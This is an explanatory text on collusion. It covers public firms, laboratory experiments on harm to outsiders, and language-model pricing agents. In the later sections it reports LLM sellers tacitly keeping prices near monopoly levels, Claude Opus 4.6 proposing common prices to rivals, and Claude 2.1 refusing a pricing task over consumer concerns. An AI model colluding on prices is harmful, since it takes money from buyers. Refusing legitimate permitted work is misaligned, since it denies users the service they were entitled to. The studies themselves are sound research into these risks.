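These cases show that public ownership doesn't reliably keep a firm out of a cartel, but not what the public firms wanted. Because the list includes only convictions, it also can't show how often public firms refuse to join.

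In theory, a public firm that wants to help buyers could have a good reason to make a deal with a private one. In *Excess Capacity Investment*, Sasaki and Wen (1998) find that total supply and welfare can both rise when a welfare-maximizing public firm produces less than it would if the two competed only once, to encourage its private rival to produce more.

Suppose that in the running example with constant unit costs, the public firm can make at most 8 units. In a single round, it makes all 8, the private firm makes 2, and the markup is 2. If they instead agree that the public firm will make 6 and the private firm 5, the markup falls to 1, the private firm's profit rises from 4 to 5, and total welfare rises from 70 to 71.5.

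The private firm is tempted to cheat by cutting its output to 3 units, which earns it 9 in that round. The public firm can then punish it by going back to 8 units, and the agreement lasts if the private firm's discount factor is at least 0.8. The threat depends on the public firm's 2 units of idle capacity. Wen and Sasaki (2001), in *Would Excess Capacity in Public Firms Be Socially Optimal?*, argue that such a threat can justify capacity that would otherwise look wasteful.

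Haraguchi and Matsumura (2017), in *Government-Leading Welfare-Improving Collusion*, study a similar deal between firms selling differentiated products. The government proposes the deal, and the private firm can reject it. Both firms gain more by cheating when they choose quantities than when they set prices, but the punishment is also harsher. Patient firms can therefore reach agreements that are better for society when they choose quantities, and impatient firms when they set prices. Haraguchi and Matsumura doubt that such deals matter in markets with many private firms, where competition already brings welfare close to its maximum.

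In these models, the public firm counts everyone's gains, so it would never agree to a deal that lowered total welfare. Mota and colleagues model a public firm that values its own profit and consumer surplus but ignores the private firm's profit. They argue this makes sense if the private firm's owners are foreign or few in number. The two firms sell identical goods, have rising marginal costs and bargain as equals over how much each produces. The table converts Mota's figures to the scale of the running example, and θ is the weight the public firm puts on consumer surplus relative to its own profit.

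| θ of the public firm | Total output, competing | Total output, colluding | Consumer surplus, competing | Consumer surplus, colluding | Total welfare, competing | Total welfare, colluding | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 6.72 | 5.82 | 22.6 | 16.9 | 46.3 | 43.8 | 0.54 |
| 0.67 | 7.20 | 7.68 | 25.9 | 29.5 | 46.1 | 47.9 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 0.67 |
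| 1.5 | 9.60 | 8.57 | 46.1 | 36.7 | 33.1 | 47.7 | 0.73 |

When the public firm puts little weight on consumers, colluding firms both cut output and buyers lose, as in an ordinary cartel. Above a weight of about 0.63, collusion instead has the public firm produce less and the private firm produce more. Buyers gain at weights up to 1 but lose at higher weights, because the public firm then cuts more output than the private firm adds. Total welfare rises at every weight above 0.63.

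When θ = 1 and the firms compete, the public firm makes 6 units and the private firm makes 2, at a price of c + 4. The public firm's last unit costs c + 6 to make, while the private firm could make another unit for little more than c + 2. Under the agreement, each firm makes 4 units. Buyers get the same total quantity at the same price, and each firm's profit rises from 6 to 8.

The gains in the last three rows come largely from correcting a problem that the public firm's objective creates. At θ = 1.5, it produces so much under competition that it loses about 15 per round. At θ = 1, the government could achieve about half the improvement in total welfare without a cartel by telling the public firm to count the private firm's profit too. Total welfare would rise from 44 to 46.1. But the public firm would produce less, and consumer surplus would fall from 32 to 25.9, so buyers would prefer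 the cartel.

These agreements are also harder to sustain than one between two selfish firms, whose critical discount factor in this market is 0.52. When the weight is above 0.63, the public firm is tempted to break the agreement by producing more than agreed, and the private firm by producing less.

The favorable result also disappears if the two firms are retailers that buy from a monopoly supplier. Mota finds that collusion between a public and a private retailer in this setting always reduces output and harms consumers, even though one of them values consumer surplus. The retailers in the model turn each unit they buy into one unit for sale, so shifting sales from one to the other saves no retailing costs.

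Public firms may also have goals other than helping consumers. In *Incentives for Anticompetitive Behavior by Public Enterprises*, Sappington and Sidak find that a public enterprise may have stronger incentives than a private firm to price below marginal cost, raise rivals' costs and block new competitors, because it cares less about profit. If its managers mainly want a larger organization, high output is not evidence that it cares about buyers. When a public firm coordinates with a private one, an authority would need to know the public firm's actual objective and costs to tell whether buyers were likely to gain.

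## Laboratory experiments in which cooperation harms an outsider

People might turn down a profitable agreement because it hurts someone, even if nobody has told them to care. Most market experiments cannot test this, because a computer plays the buyers. Other experiments add an outsider, a person or organization that loses real money when the players cooperate and has no say in the game.

### A repeated game with a student organization as the public

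In Johnsen and Kvaløy's *Conspiracy Against the Public* (2018), 120 students at the University of Stavanger in Norway played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, a pair had a 3/4 chance of playing another, so matches lasted four rounds on average. Everyone got a new partner after each match, and each session had at least 31 matches.

Half the students played the ordinary game. For the other half, each defection also sent 25 units to the university's student organization, which looks after student welfare and campus life. The students' own payoffs were the same in both versions, and the choices were labeled A and B in the instructions.

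| Choices | Payoffs of the two players | Student organization | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 40 and 40 | 0 | 80 |
| One cooperates, one defects | 12 and 50 | 25 | 87 |
| Both defect | 25 and 25 | 50 | 100 |

When the two players cooperate, they gain 30 between them and the organization loses 50. Total welfare is highest when both defect, as it was for the two sellers choosing between 3 and 4 units.

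Self-interest can sustain cooperation in this game. A player who cheats gains 10 immediately and loses 15 in every later round if both then defect, so the critical discount factor is 0.4, well below the 0.75 chance of another round. Concern for the organization should make cooperation harder to sustain. If a player values each unit the organization receives at a fraction θ of a unit of their own, the immediate gain from cheating rises to 10 + 25θ and the loss in each later round falls to 15 − 50θ. Once θ exceeds 0.2, the threat of permanent defection is too weak to keep the players cooperating.

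At first, the students behaved as if they cared about the organization. In the opening round of the first match, 35% cooperated when cooperation would hurt it, compared with 55% in the ordinary game. Over the whole first match, the rates were 23% and 44%.

The pattern reversed as students gained experience. Over all rounds of the first 31 matches, they cooperated 48% of the time when it hurt the organization and 37% when it hurt nobody, a difference significant only at the 10% level. In the opening rounds of those matches, the rates were 57% and 49%, and the difference was not significant. The evidence looks stronger in regressions that control for the students' characteristics and the length of matches. They show no clear difference in the first ten matches, a gap of 16 percentage points in the next ten, and 21 points after that. Pairs also kept cooperating for a larger share of each match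 when cooperation hurt the organization.

The reversal is less secure than these regressions suggest. The 20 students in a session kept meeting each other, so a whole session could drift toward cooperation, and each version of the game had only three sessions. The regressions account for repeated decisions by the same student but not for this drift. Average earnings per round rise with cooperation, so they roughly indicate how much sessions varied. They were about 29, 30 and 33 units in the three ordinary sessions, and 30, 33 and 35 in the other three. Earnings therefore varied by about 4 or 5 units between sessions of the same version, while the averages for the two versions differed by only about 2.

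Johnsen and Kvaløy worded the finding more cautiously when they published the study in 2021. They wrote that harm to the public "tends to increase" collusion, and that experienced students cooperate at least as much as they would without the harm. It seems fairly safe to conclude that the students' initial reluctance did not last. It is much less certain that the harm itself made them cooperate more.

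### How harm could bring partners closer

Johnsen and Kvaløy take their explanation from a theory about gifts that Malmendier and Schmidt (2012) proposed in *You Owe Me*. In this theory, a person puts more weight on another's payoff when the other behaves better than expected, and less when the other behaves worse. The reciprocal managers in earlier models reacted similarly, but they judged a rival's behavior against what they thought was fair.

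Students who know that cooperation hurts the organization may expect less cooperation. A partner who cooperates anyway then surprises them more than in the ordinary game, and they put more weight on that partner's payoff. This extra weight can be enough to sustain cooperation. At θ = 0.3, for example, a player who doesn't care about the partner loses nothing from being punished, so no threat could sustain cooperation. If the player also puts a weight of λ = 0.25 on the partner's payoff, the critical discount factor is 0.74, just below the chance of another round.

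Johnsen and Kvaløy illustrate the idea with a cartel in lysine, an additive for animal feed. The world's five largest producers doubled its price for several years and overcharged their customers by an estimated $140 million. One member was taped saying, "Our competitors are our friends. Our customers are the enemy." The cartel was already running by then, so the friendship could have come from shared profits or the shared risk of prosecution rather than from hurting customers.

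Malmendier and Schmidt tested their theory with a different kind of favor. A decision maker earned a fixed wage to buy one of two products for a client. The producer of the chosen product earned 16 tokens, and the other earned nothing. One producer could send the decision maker a gift of two tokens before either producer knew what its product would be worth. Partners changed every round, and producers never learned which product the decision maker had picked, so a gift could not lead to future favors.

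Decision makers chose that producer's product 34% of the time when gifts were impossible, 68% after a gift, and 21% when the producer could have sent a gift but did not. Even when the product was clearly worse for the client, almost half chose it after a gift, compared with less than 10% when gifts were impossible. A gift three times as large raised the overall rate to only 50%, compared with 68% for the smaller gift. Malmendier and Schmidt suggest that decision makers expected the larger gift more, so it surprised them less.

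The gift also had a larger effect when a client bore the cost than when decision makers bought for themselves. Johnsen and Kvaløy cite this as a sign that harm to a third party strengthens favors, but a simpler explanation is that people return favors more readily with someone else's money than with their own. In the proof in Malmendier and Schmidt's online appendix, a gift strengthens the bond equally in both situations, and the decision maker gives the client's loss less weight than a personal one. Testing Johnsen and Kvaløy's idea would require comparing a favor that hurts someone with a favor that hurts nobody.

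The same proof implies that the more a choice harms the client, the stronger the bond the gift must create. If the gift giver's product is worth 6 tokens less to the client than the alternative, the gift must multiply the weight the decision maker puts on the giver's payoff by at least 1.375. If the product is worth 16 tokens less, the gift must double that weight. In some extra rounds with a 16-token loss, decision makers were no more likely to favor producers who had sent a gift than those who had withheld one.

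The timing of Johnsen and Kvaløy's results also fits the theory poorly. By the last ten matches, more than 60% of students opened by cooperating at the organization's expense, a higher rate than in the ordinary game. A cooperative partner should by then have surprised these students less than those in the ordinary game, and so should have earned less extra weight. Yet the gap between the two groups was widest in these matches. The theory could still be right if bonds in the early matches created lasting habits, but the experiment did not test this.

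### Single encounters and guilt

Engel and Zhurakhovska (2014), in *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities*, found that harm to an outsider significantly reduced conditional cooperation, which means cooperating if one expects the other player to do so. In their experiment, two people played a prisoner's dilemma once, and a third lost money if at least one of them cooperated.

Engel and Zhurakhovska argue that only guilt aversion can explain this result, and that inequity aversion, reciprocity and concern for the total payoff cannot. A guilt-averse person dislikes letting down someone who expected better. Guilt was strongest when the players enriched themselves at the outsider's expense, as a cartel does.

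Engel and Zhurakhovska first released this study in January 2012 as *Harm on an Innocent Outsider as a Lubricant of Cooperation*, a title suggesting that harm helps people cooperate. In August 2014 they revised the same discussion paper, gave it its present title and reported that harm reduces conditional cooperation, so citations of the old title do not support Johnsen and Kvaløy's result.

A newer, preregistered experiment supports the 2014 finding. Haucap, Heldman and Rau (2022), in *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities*, asked pairs of participants to choose between a "high price" and a "low price". Each player earned €14 if both chose the high price and €10 if both chose the low price. If only one chose the low price, that player earned €16 and the other €8. A third person had €6, and in one version of the game lost half of it if both players chose the high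 price.

When the high price would hurt a third person, 38% of players chose it, compared with 52% when it would not (p = 0.030). The players then played a second game with a new partner, whose age, gender and semesters of study they knew, and the rates fell to 30% and 47%.

Most of the reduction came from women. In the first game, the share of women choosing the high price fell from 52% to 32% when that price harmed an outsider, while the share of men fell only from 51% to 46%. In the harmful game, women who scored above the median on a measure of shame and guilt chose the high price 22% of the time, compared with 52% for other women. This fits the guilt explanation, although the direct comparison between women and men in the harmful game was only marginally significant (p = 0.066).

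In the Norwegian experiment, women made up two thirds of the students whose cooperation hurt the organization, but only half of those in the ordinary game. If women do hold back more, this imbalance could explain some of the initial reluctance, but not the later reversal, because a group with more women should have cooperated less.

Guilt did not stop decision makers in Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment from favoring gift givers over their clients. In one treatment, clients learned who had sent a gift and which product the decision maker had chosen, yet decision makers favored the gift giver about as often as they did without this disclosure. They may have felt guilty either way, since they had to disappoint either the client or the gift giver. Members of a cartel are in a similar position once they depend on each other.

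### Outsiders in the same room and in another one

Delaney and Jacobson (2013) found in *Those Outsiders* that contributions to a shared project fell by roughly half when contributing hurt people in the same session, but hardly changed when it hurt people in another room.

The 236 participants, at Georgia State University, played in groups of four. In each of eight rounds, everyone had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common fund. A kept token was worth 2 cents to its owner. A contributed token paid 1 cent to each of the four members, so the group gained 2 cents but the contributor lost 1. In the version with outsiders, each contributed token also took 3 cents from each of two outsiders, which reduced the combined earnings of the group and the outsiders by 4 cents.

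Members contributed 47% of their tokens when there were no outsiders, and 25% when the outsiders belonged to other groups in the same session. They contributed 43% when the outsiders were in a separate room, doing a short survey for a fixed payment minus their losses. The difference between 47% and 43% was not statistically significant.

Delaney and Jacobson describe the difference as one of contact, but nobody had to talk to the outsiders in either case. The outsiders in the same session were also in the same position as the people hurting them. The computer chose them secretly, so all participants knew they might be outsiders to another group. They could not protect themselves by holding back, because no group saw what the others were doing until the end, but the possibility may still have made them imagine being harmed. Buyers are rarely in the same position as the firms that sell to them.

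The comparison between the two kinds of outsider includes only ten groups with outsiders in another room. The difference is no longer significant when only the first of each participant's two games is counted (p = 0.142).

In another version, members took turns being the one who earned 3 cents from every token in the fund. They could then trade favors by contributing during the turn of someone who had been generous to them. Members contributed about 36% of their tokens during others' turns, whether or not this hurt people in the same session. On average, they returned about 0.9 tokens for every token they had received. These groups may have shown little restraint toward outsiders because members had favors to return, or because each contributed token now destroyed only 2 cents of value overall.

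Even when group members hold back, they may not do so out of sympathy for outsiders. Delaney and Jacobson describe an experiment by Engel and Rockenbach in which group members contributed less when there were bystanders, except when the members could not end up earning less than the bystanders. Members who hold back for this reason are worried about falling behind. A seller with the same worry would do little to protect customers who are poorer than it is.

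### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in how much harm cooperation does, how often people meet and who the outsider is. The table compares cooperation rates, except for Delaney and Jacobson, where it uses the share of tokens that members contributed when they all had the same return. In the running example, the corresponding loss is 3.5 when the two sellers move from selfish competition to monopoly.

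| Experiment | Outsiders' loss per unit the players gain | Cooperation without harm | Cooperation with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnsen and Kvaløy, very first round | 1.7 | 55% | 35% |
| Johnsen and Kvaløy, all rounds | 1.7 | 37% | 48% |
| Delaney and Jacobson, outsiders in the same session | 3 | 47% | 25% |
| Delaney and Jacobson, outsiders in another room | 3 | 47% | 43% |
| Haucap and colleagues, first game | 0.4 | 52% | 38% |

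The size of the harm alone cannot explain why the results differ. The harm was smallest in Haucap and colleagues' game, where mutual cooperation still raised the three people's combined payoff from €26 to €31, yet people held back from cooperating. Experienced students in Norway did not hold back, even though cooperation in their game lowered the combined payoff.

The size of the harm does seem to matter when the rest of the situation stays the same. Haucap and colleagues report that cooperation in Engel and Zhurakhovska's experiment fell as the harm rose. Johnsen and Kvaløy cite a bribery experiment in which people offered fewer bribes when the harm to the public was high. They also cite an experiment by Bland and Nikiforakis in which people gave up some money to avoid causing large harm to a third party, but ignored the harm when their own incentives to cause it were strong enough.

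Repetition can create such incentives. In a single encounter, cooperation depends largely on goodwill, and someone who feels goodwill toward a partner may feel it toward an outsider too. In Johnsen and Kvaløy's game, selfish players also had a reason to cooperate. Similarly, in Dreber and colleagues' repeated games, generosity predicted cooperation only when self-interest could not support it. Self-interest could explain why the students' reluctance faded, but not why they would cooperate more than students whose cooperation hurt nobody.

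Delaney and Jacobson's participants also met repeatedly, but they knew the game would end after eight rounds, which removes the selfish reason to cooperate. With equal returns and no outsiders, contributions fell from 45% in the first round to 30% in the last. With equal returns and outsiders present, they fell from 41% to 20%. People became less considerate of outsiders over time in Norway, but not in Georgia. In a repeated bribery game by Abbink and colleagues, corrupt relationships grew even though they harmed the public, but the harm did not increase corruption.

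Experience also changes what people expect from each other. The Norwegian students saw one partner after another cooperate at the organization's expense. In Haucap and colleagues' game, people who expected their partner to cooperate were much more likely to cooperate themselves. Someone who is reluctant to cause harm at first may stop being reluctant after seeing that few others are. Haucap and colleagues warn that their results need testing in repeated settings before anyone applies them to markets.

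The outsider in Norway was also an institution. Cooperation deprived it of a donation, whereas in the other two experiments cooperation reduced a person's earnings. Many final customers are similarly remote from the people who set prices. Sellers in established markets also tend to be experienced and to interact with no fixed end date, so their situation has most of the features associated with weak restraint in these experiments.

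Cartel members can also often talk to each other, unlike the players in these games. Delaney and Jacobson describe work by Schwartz-Shea and Simmons in which cooperation between players reduced donations to a charity. Players cooperated more when they could communicate, and also when they thought the charity less deserving. The experiments had no version without a charity, so they cannot show how much the harm to the charity reduced cooperation, or how much of that reduction communication reversed.

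## Language models fine-tuned on selfish or Kantian preferences and set to price

Developers can change a language model's preferences by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They trained one to be selfish and the other to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it does. When pairs of these models competed on price, the moral pair charged less than the selfish pair. Lu and colleagues suggest that the moral training could reduce tacit collusion, but theory predicts that it would increase it if "everyone" means only the sellers.

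### The Kantian weight

The moral copy's preference is called homo moralis. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, showed that evolution can favor it when people cannot observe each other's preferences. With two players, the agent maximizes

U = (1 − κ) × (own payoff, given what the other does) + κ × (own payoff if the other did the same).

The weight κ, or degree of morality, ranges from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for a pure Kantian. The second term refers to Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. With more than two players, κ is the probability that each of the others would switch to the agent's own strategy. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) treats this probability as a way to express a preference, so the agent need not believe that anyone will actually switch.

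A Kantian agent puts no value on anyone else's payoff. In the running example, a seller that adds a fourth unit earns 20 if its rival stays at 3, but only 16 if the rival does the same. With κ = 0.5, adding the unit is worth 18, the same as staying at 3. Any higher κ makes staying at 3 the better choice, even in a single round.

### Training on solved dilemmas

Lu and colleagues first tested the original GPT-4o on prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. The model cooperated about 97% of the time as first mover and 98% in reply to cooperation. Human subjects in Van Leeuwen and Alger's *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* cooperated about 30% of the time in both cases. GPT-4o also hardly reacted to changes in the payoffs. Even when the prompt told it to earn as many points as possible for itself,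 it almost always met cooperation with cooperation.

The researchers then fine-tuned each copy on 400 solved dilemmas with different payoffs. They calculated the best strategy for a selfish agent or one with κ = 0.5, assuming opponents cooperated as often as the human subjects had. The training answers spelled out this calculation.

In one dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 81 and mutual defection gives each 38. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 90 and leaves the other with 34. If the first mover cooperates, a selfish second mover defects, because 90 is more than 81. A Kantian second mover also considers what would happen if both players followed this rule. They would average 62 when the first mover cooperated, which is less than 81, so it cooperates.

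The moral copy seems to have learned some of this reasoning. In five of six test dilemmas, it always cooperated when the other player did. In the sixth, two players would average 50 if one defected and the other cooperated, but only 45 if both cooperated, so mutual cooperation is not the best shared rule. In that dilemma, the copy responded to cooperation by cooperating only 32% of the time.

The selfish copy learned less consistently. It always defected as second mover but always cooperated as first mover, which did not fit its stated beliefs about opponents. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too many cases where cooperating first was the best choice.

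### The pricing test

The sellers set prices p₁ and p₂ for slightly different products that cost 1 per unit to make. Seller 1's sales were

q₁ = 100 × e^(8 − 4p₁) / (e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂) + 1).

Economists call this logit demand. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. Selfish sellers in a single round would charge 1.473, and a monopolist selling both products would charge 1.925. The market and the prompts come from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024).

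Each pair played three runs of 300 rounds under each of two prompts. In every round, the models received recent prices and profits, along with their own notes. Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority. One favored high prices by warning against actions that undermine profitability. The other, competitive prompt encouraged risky experiments and noted that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Neither prompt mentioned the buyers' welfare or the Kantian rule.

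The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds.

| Sellers | Prompt favoring high prices | Competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two original models | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Two selfish copies | 1.726 | 1.475 |
| Two moral copies | 1.639 | 1.436 |
| Mixed pair: selfish copy | 1.656 | 1.483 |
| Mixed pair: moral copy | 1.683 | 1.490 |

Under the prompt favoring high prices, the original models set prices 81% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, the selfish copies 56% and the moral copies 37%. Under the competitive prompt, the moral copies ended up slightly below the competitive price. Lu and colleagues call this consistent with a Kantian preference for "outcomes that could be universalized".

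### What universalizing among sellers predicts

In the running example, a seller with degree of morality κ maximizes

(1 − κ)q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂) + κq₁(12 − 2q₁).

The last term is what it would earn if its rival copied its output. The seller stops expanding when

(1 − κ)(12 − 2q₁ − q₂) + κ(12 − 4q₁) = 0.

If both sellers have the same κ and produce the same amount q, this becomes 12 − (3 + κ)q = 0, and therefore

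q = 12/(3 + κ).

This is the output of two sellers who put a weight of λ = κ on each other's profit and none on consumers. At κ = 0.5, the markup is 5.14 instead of 4, and at κ = 1 it is the monopoly markup of 6. A price cut looks less attractive to a seller that imagines its rival copying it, because the cut would then win no customers from that rival. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) shows that altruists and Kantians with equal weights face the same condition in a wide class of symmetric games. *A Kantian Analysis of Pricing and R & D* (Donduran and Ünveren, 2021) treats Kantian pricing as a form of cooperation among firms and compares it with a cartel.

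The same reasoning gives a single-round price of 1.71 for two sellers with κ = 0.5 in the logit market. No κ between 0 and 1 gives a price below 1.473, so Kantian reasoning among sellers cannot explain the price of 1.436.

Repetition could matter, because Alger and Weibull find that morality sometimes weakens the threat of punishment enough to hinder cooperation. In the logit market, sellers with κ = 0.5 need a discount factor of at least 0.42 to sustain the monopoly price, compared with 0.39 for selfish sellers. The difference is small, and the Kantian sellers would still charge 1.71 if collusion failed.

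Kantian sellers and sellers who value their rivals' profits behave differently against a selfish rival. In the running example, a seller with λ = 1 withdraws and leaves its rival a monopoly. A seller with κ = 1 makes 3 units whatever the rival does, because 3 is the best output for both to choose. The selfish rival then makes 4.5 units, and the markup is 4.5. *Kant-Nash Equilibria in a Quantity-Setting Oligopoly* (Long, 2016) models markets that contain both Kantian and selfish firms.

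For the mixed pair in the logit market, theory predicts a price of about 1.69 for a seller with κ = 0.5 and 1.57 for its selfish rival. The moral copy charged only 0.03 more than the selfish one under one prompt and 0.01 more under the other. Lu and colleagues observed that the moral copy tended to settle on a price and rarely change it, which let the selfish copy earn more. They give the number of mixed runs as three in one place and two in another.

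Under the prompt favoring high prices, the mixed pair also charged less than two selfish copies. This fits the finding in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that differences between sellers weaken tacit collusion, but it does not explain why two identical moral copies charged even less.

### Why the moral copies may have charged less

Chance is a serious possible explanation for the differences, because each pair had only three runs. Each average includes 60 prices per seller, but prices from consecutive rounds of the same run are not independent. Even if all three moral runs had ended below all three selfish runs, luck alone would produce that result one time in twenty. The three matching pairs ranked in the same order under both prompts, which makes pure chance somewhat less likely.

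The prompt also had a larger effect than the choice between selfish and moral training. Switching prompts changed the matching pairs' prices by 0.20 to 0.31, while replacing two selfish copies with two moral ones lowered prices by 0.09 under one prompt and 0.04 under the other. The moral copy's instructions included the Kantian rule during training but asked for profit in the pricing test, so it may not have applied the rule. If it instead stopped experimenting earlier, its price would depend on where it happened to stop.

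Fine-tuning changed other preferences too. Lu and colleagues fitted a model of preferences to each version's choices in the games. It combines κ with Fehr and Schmidt's α, the dislike of earning less than the other player, and β, the dislike of earning more. The estimates of α were all close to zero. The last column shows the markups that each set of estimates would allow in a single round of the running example, where the markup is 4 for selfish sellers and 6 for a monopoly.

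| Version | Estimated κ | Estimated β | Possible markups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | 0.61 | 4.0 to 6.9 |
| Selfish | 0.17 | 0.22 | 4.5 to 5.2 |
| Moral | 0.41 | 0.44 | 5.0 to 6.7 |

A dislike of being ahead discourages undercutting, so the fall in β could help explain why both fine-tuned pairs charged less than the original models. It cannot explain why the moral pair charged less than the selfish pair, because the moral copy had a higher β and a higher κ, both of which should have raised its price. Lu and colleagues caution that these estimates summarize behavior in the games and do not reveal the model's true preferences.

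Training may also have had effects that none of these weights captures. Fine-tuning on the dilemmas raised GPT-4o's score from 0.22 to 0.84 on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, even though nothing in the dilemmas concerned harmful requests. A similar side effect could have changed prices, and the study had no copy of the model fine-tuned on unrelated material to check for this.

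### Putting buyers inside the rule

A Kantian seller could also ask what would happen if everyone priced as it does and it might turn out to be a buyer. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be either of the two sellers or any one of the buyers, who share consumer surplus equally. The training dilemmas already worked in a similar way, since the model was equally likely to move first or second. The condition for each seller's output then becomes

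12 − (3 + κ)q + 2κq = 0, so q = 12/(3 − κ).

The added term, 2κq, is the buyers' gain from extra output, weighted by κ. Output is the same as when sellers weight their rival's profit and consumer surplus equally (λ = θ = κ), and the number of buyers makes no difference.

| κ | Markup, sellers only | Markup, buyers included | Logit price, sellers only | Logit price, buyers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
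| 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.473 | 1.473 |
| 0.5 | 5.14 | 2.4 | 1.711 | 1.435 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 1.925 | 1.000 |

If the rule includes buyers and κ = 0.5, the predicted logit price is almost exactly the 1.436 that the moral copies charged under the competitive prompt. This match is the best support for Lu and colleagues' interpretation, since the moral copies might have extended their rule to buyers without being trained to. But the same copies charged 1.639 under the other prompt, which is closer to the prediction for a rule that includes only sellers. Neither version of the rule fits both results, and with so few runs the close match could easily be a coincidence.

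A better test would train two moral copies with the same κ on dilemmas in which cooperation harms an outsider. The first copy's universalized rule would cover only the two players, while the second copy would be equally likely to end up as a player or the outsider. If the rule carries over to pricing, the first should charge more than a selfish copy and the second should charge less. The test would also need dozens of runs, prompts with and without the rule, and a control copy fine-tuned on unrelated problems.

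Studies of people and of trading suggest some designs for pricing tests. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) compares the choices people make when they know their role with the choices they make behind a veil of ignorance, before they know it. In *Social Preferences and Collusion* (Cotten, Li and Santore, 2020), human sellers produced collusive quantities less often when the consumer was a person rather than a robot. A pricing test could similarly vary whether another agent receives the buyers' surplus.

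It would be safer to keep κ below 1 in such a test, because pure Kantians (κ = 1) can miss worthwhile trades. In *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (2025), each agent chooses both a selling price and the highest price it would pay as a buyer. Pure Kantians consider only their own strategy, so one agent's selling price can end up above what the other will pay.

### Newer models

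The results may not carry over to current models. Lu and colleagues also ran the games on two small OpenAI reasoning models from 2025, o3-mini and o4-mini, which almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemmas, but they did not run the pricing test on them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and found that cooperation varied across developers and model generations. A newer model could therefore start from very different preferences, and the same fine-tuning might move its prices in another direction.

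As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the pricing test on a newer model. The closest recent work, *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), trained three models with moral rewards in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has no buyers.

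## Language-model sellers told about buyers or told to protect them

A company that wants a language model to set its prices is more likely to give the model instructions than to fine-tune it on moral dilemmas, and the obvious instruction is to make money. Adding a few words about competition or low prices might protect buyers, but models don't follow instructions as exactly as sellers in economic theory follow their objectives.

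### Told only to make a profit

The market and prompts in the fine-tuning study came from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer updated in August 2026. In their main experiment, two copies of GPT-4 competed for 300 rounds, keeping notes from round to round. They could not send messages, and they were not told the demand formula or that the competitor was a computer. The researchers ran each prompt 21 times.

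Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level of 1.473. Under the competitive prompt, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.689. Under the prompt favoring high prices, prices were much higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price of 1.925. When the researchers repeated the test of the high-price prompt in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79.

These prices cost buyers more than they earn the sellers. When both sellers charge p, consumer surplus in this market is

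25 × ln(1 + 2e^(8 − 4p)),

compared with a market where neither product is on sale. It is 71.5 at the competitive price and 32.7 at the monopoly price. Moving from competition to monopoly therefore takes 38.8 from buyers and gives the two sellers 22.9.

One model raised the interests of buyers without being asked. Before the main experiment, the researchers tested several models as the only seller in a market. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of three runs, and in one refusal it wrote that its advice could "take advantage of consumers". The researchers chose GPT-4 for the main experiment because it found the monopoly price every time. A company might also choose the model that most reliably finds the most profitable price.

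Sellers that can talk to each other may collude openly. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models running simulated vending-machine businesses colluded by communicating with each other. In the simulation, called Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals.

### High prices with little punishment

Fish and colleagues argue that fear of price wars helps keep prices high. To test this, they returned to early rounds of finished runs and replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The seller's next price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The notes therefore affect prices, but these effects are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices. They could add up over many rounds, although only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the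 sellers' plans mentioned a price war.

The sellers also reacted mildly to each other. Under the prompt that led to higher prices, a seller cut its next price by about 1 cent for every 10 cents its rival had cut. Prices depended on the seller's own previous price too, so if a rival permanently cut its price by 10 cents, the seller would eventually cut its own by about 2 cents. A perfectly patient seller that expected this response would charge only about 1.56. Under the competitive prompt, the eventual response was about 0.3 cents, which would justify a price of 1.485, well below the actual average of 1.689. But these estimates come from ordinary price changes, and a very large cut might provoke a harsher reaction.

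Fish and colleagues changed the competitive prompt to say that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. If the threat of a price war had been holding prices up, making the sellers less patient should have lowered them more.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found almost the opposite combination. Garra's estimates imply that, under both prompts, a seller would eventually match more than 90% of a rival's permanent price cut. Yet the average price under the competitive prompt was below the competitive level.

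A high price is therefore weak evidence of punishment, and a seller that watches its rival's price closely won't necessarily charge a high one. Some sellers may keep prices high out of habit, staying near a price that earns a decent profit without being threatened by a rival or concerned for it. Under the prompt that led to higher prices, GPT-4 often wrote in its plans about staying within a profitable range. If habit is the cause, measures that make punishment harder, such as hiding rivals' prices, might not help buyers much.

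### Told not to collude or to keep prices low

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested a wider range of instructions in the same market. The sellers were copies of a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers. They started near the competitive price and played 20 runs of 300 rounds under each prompt.

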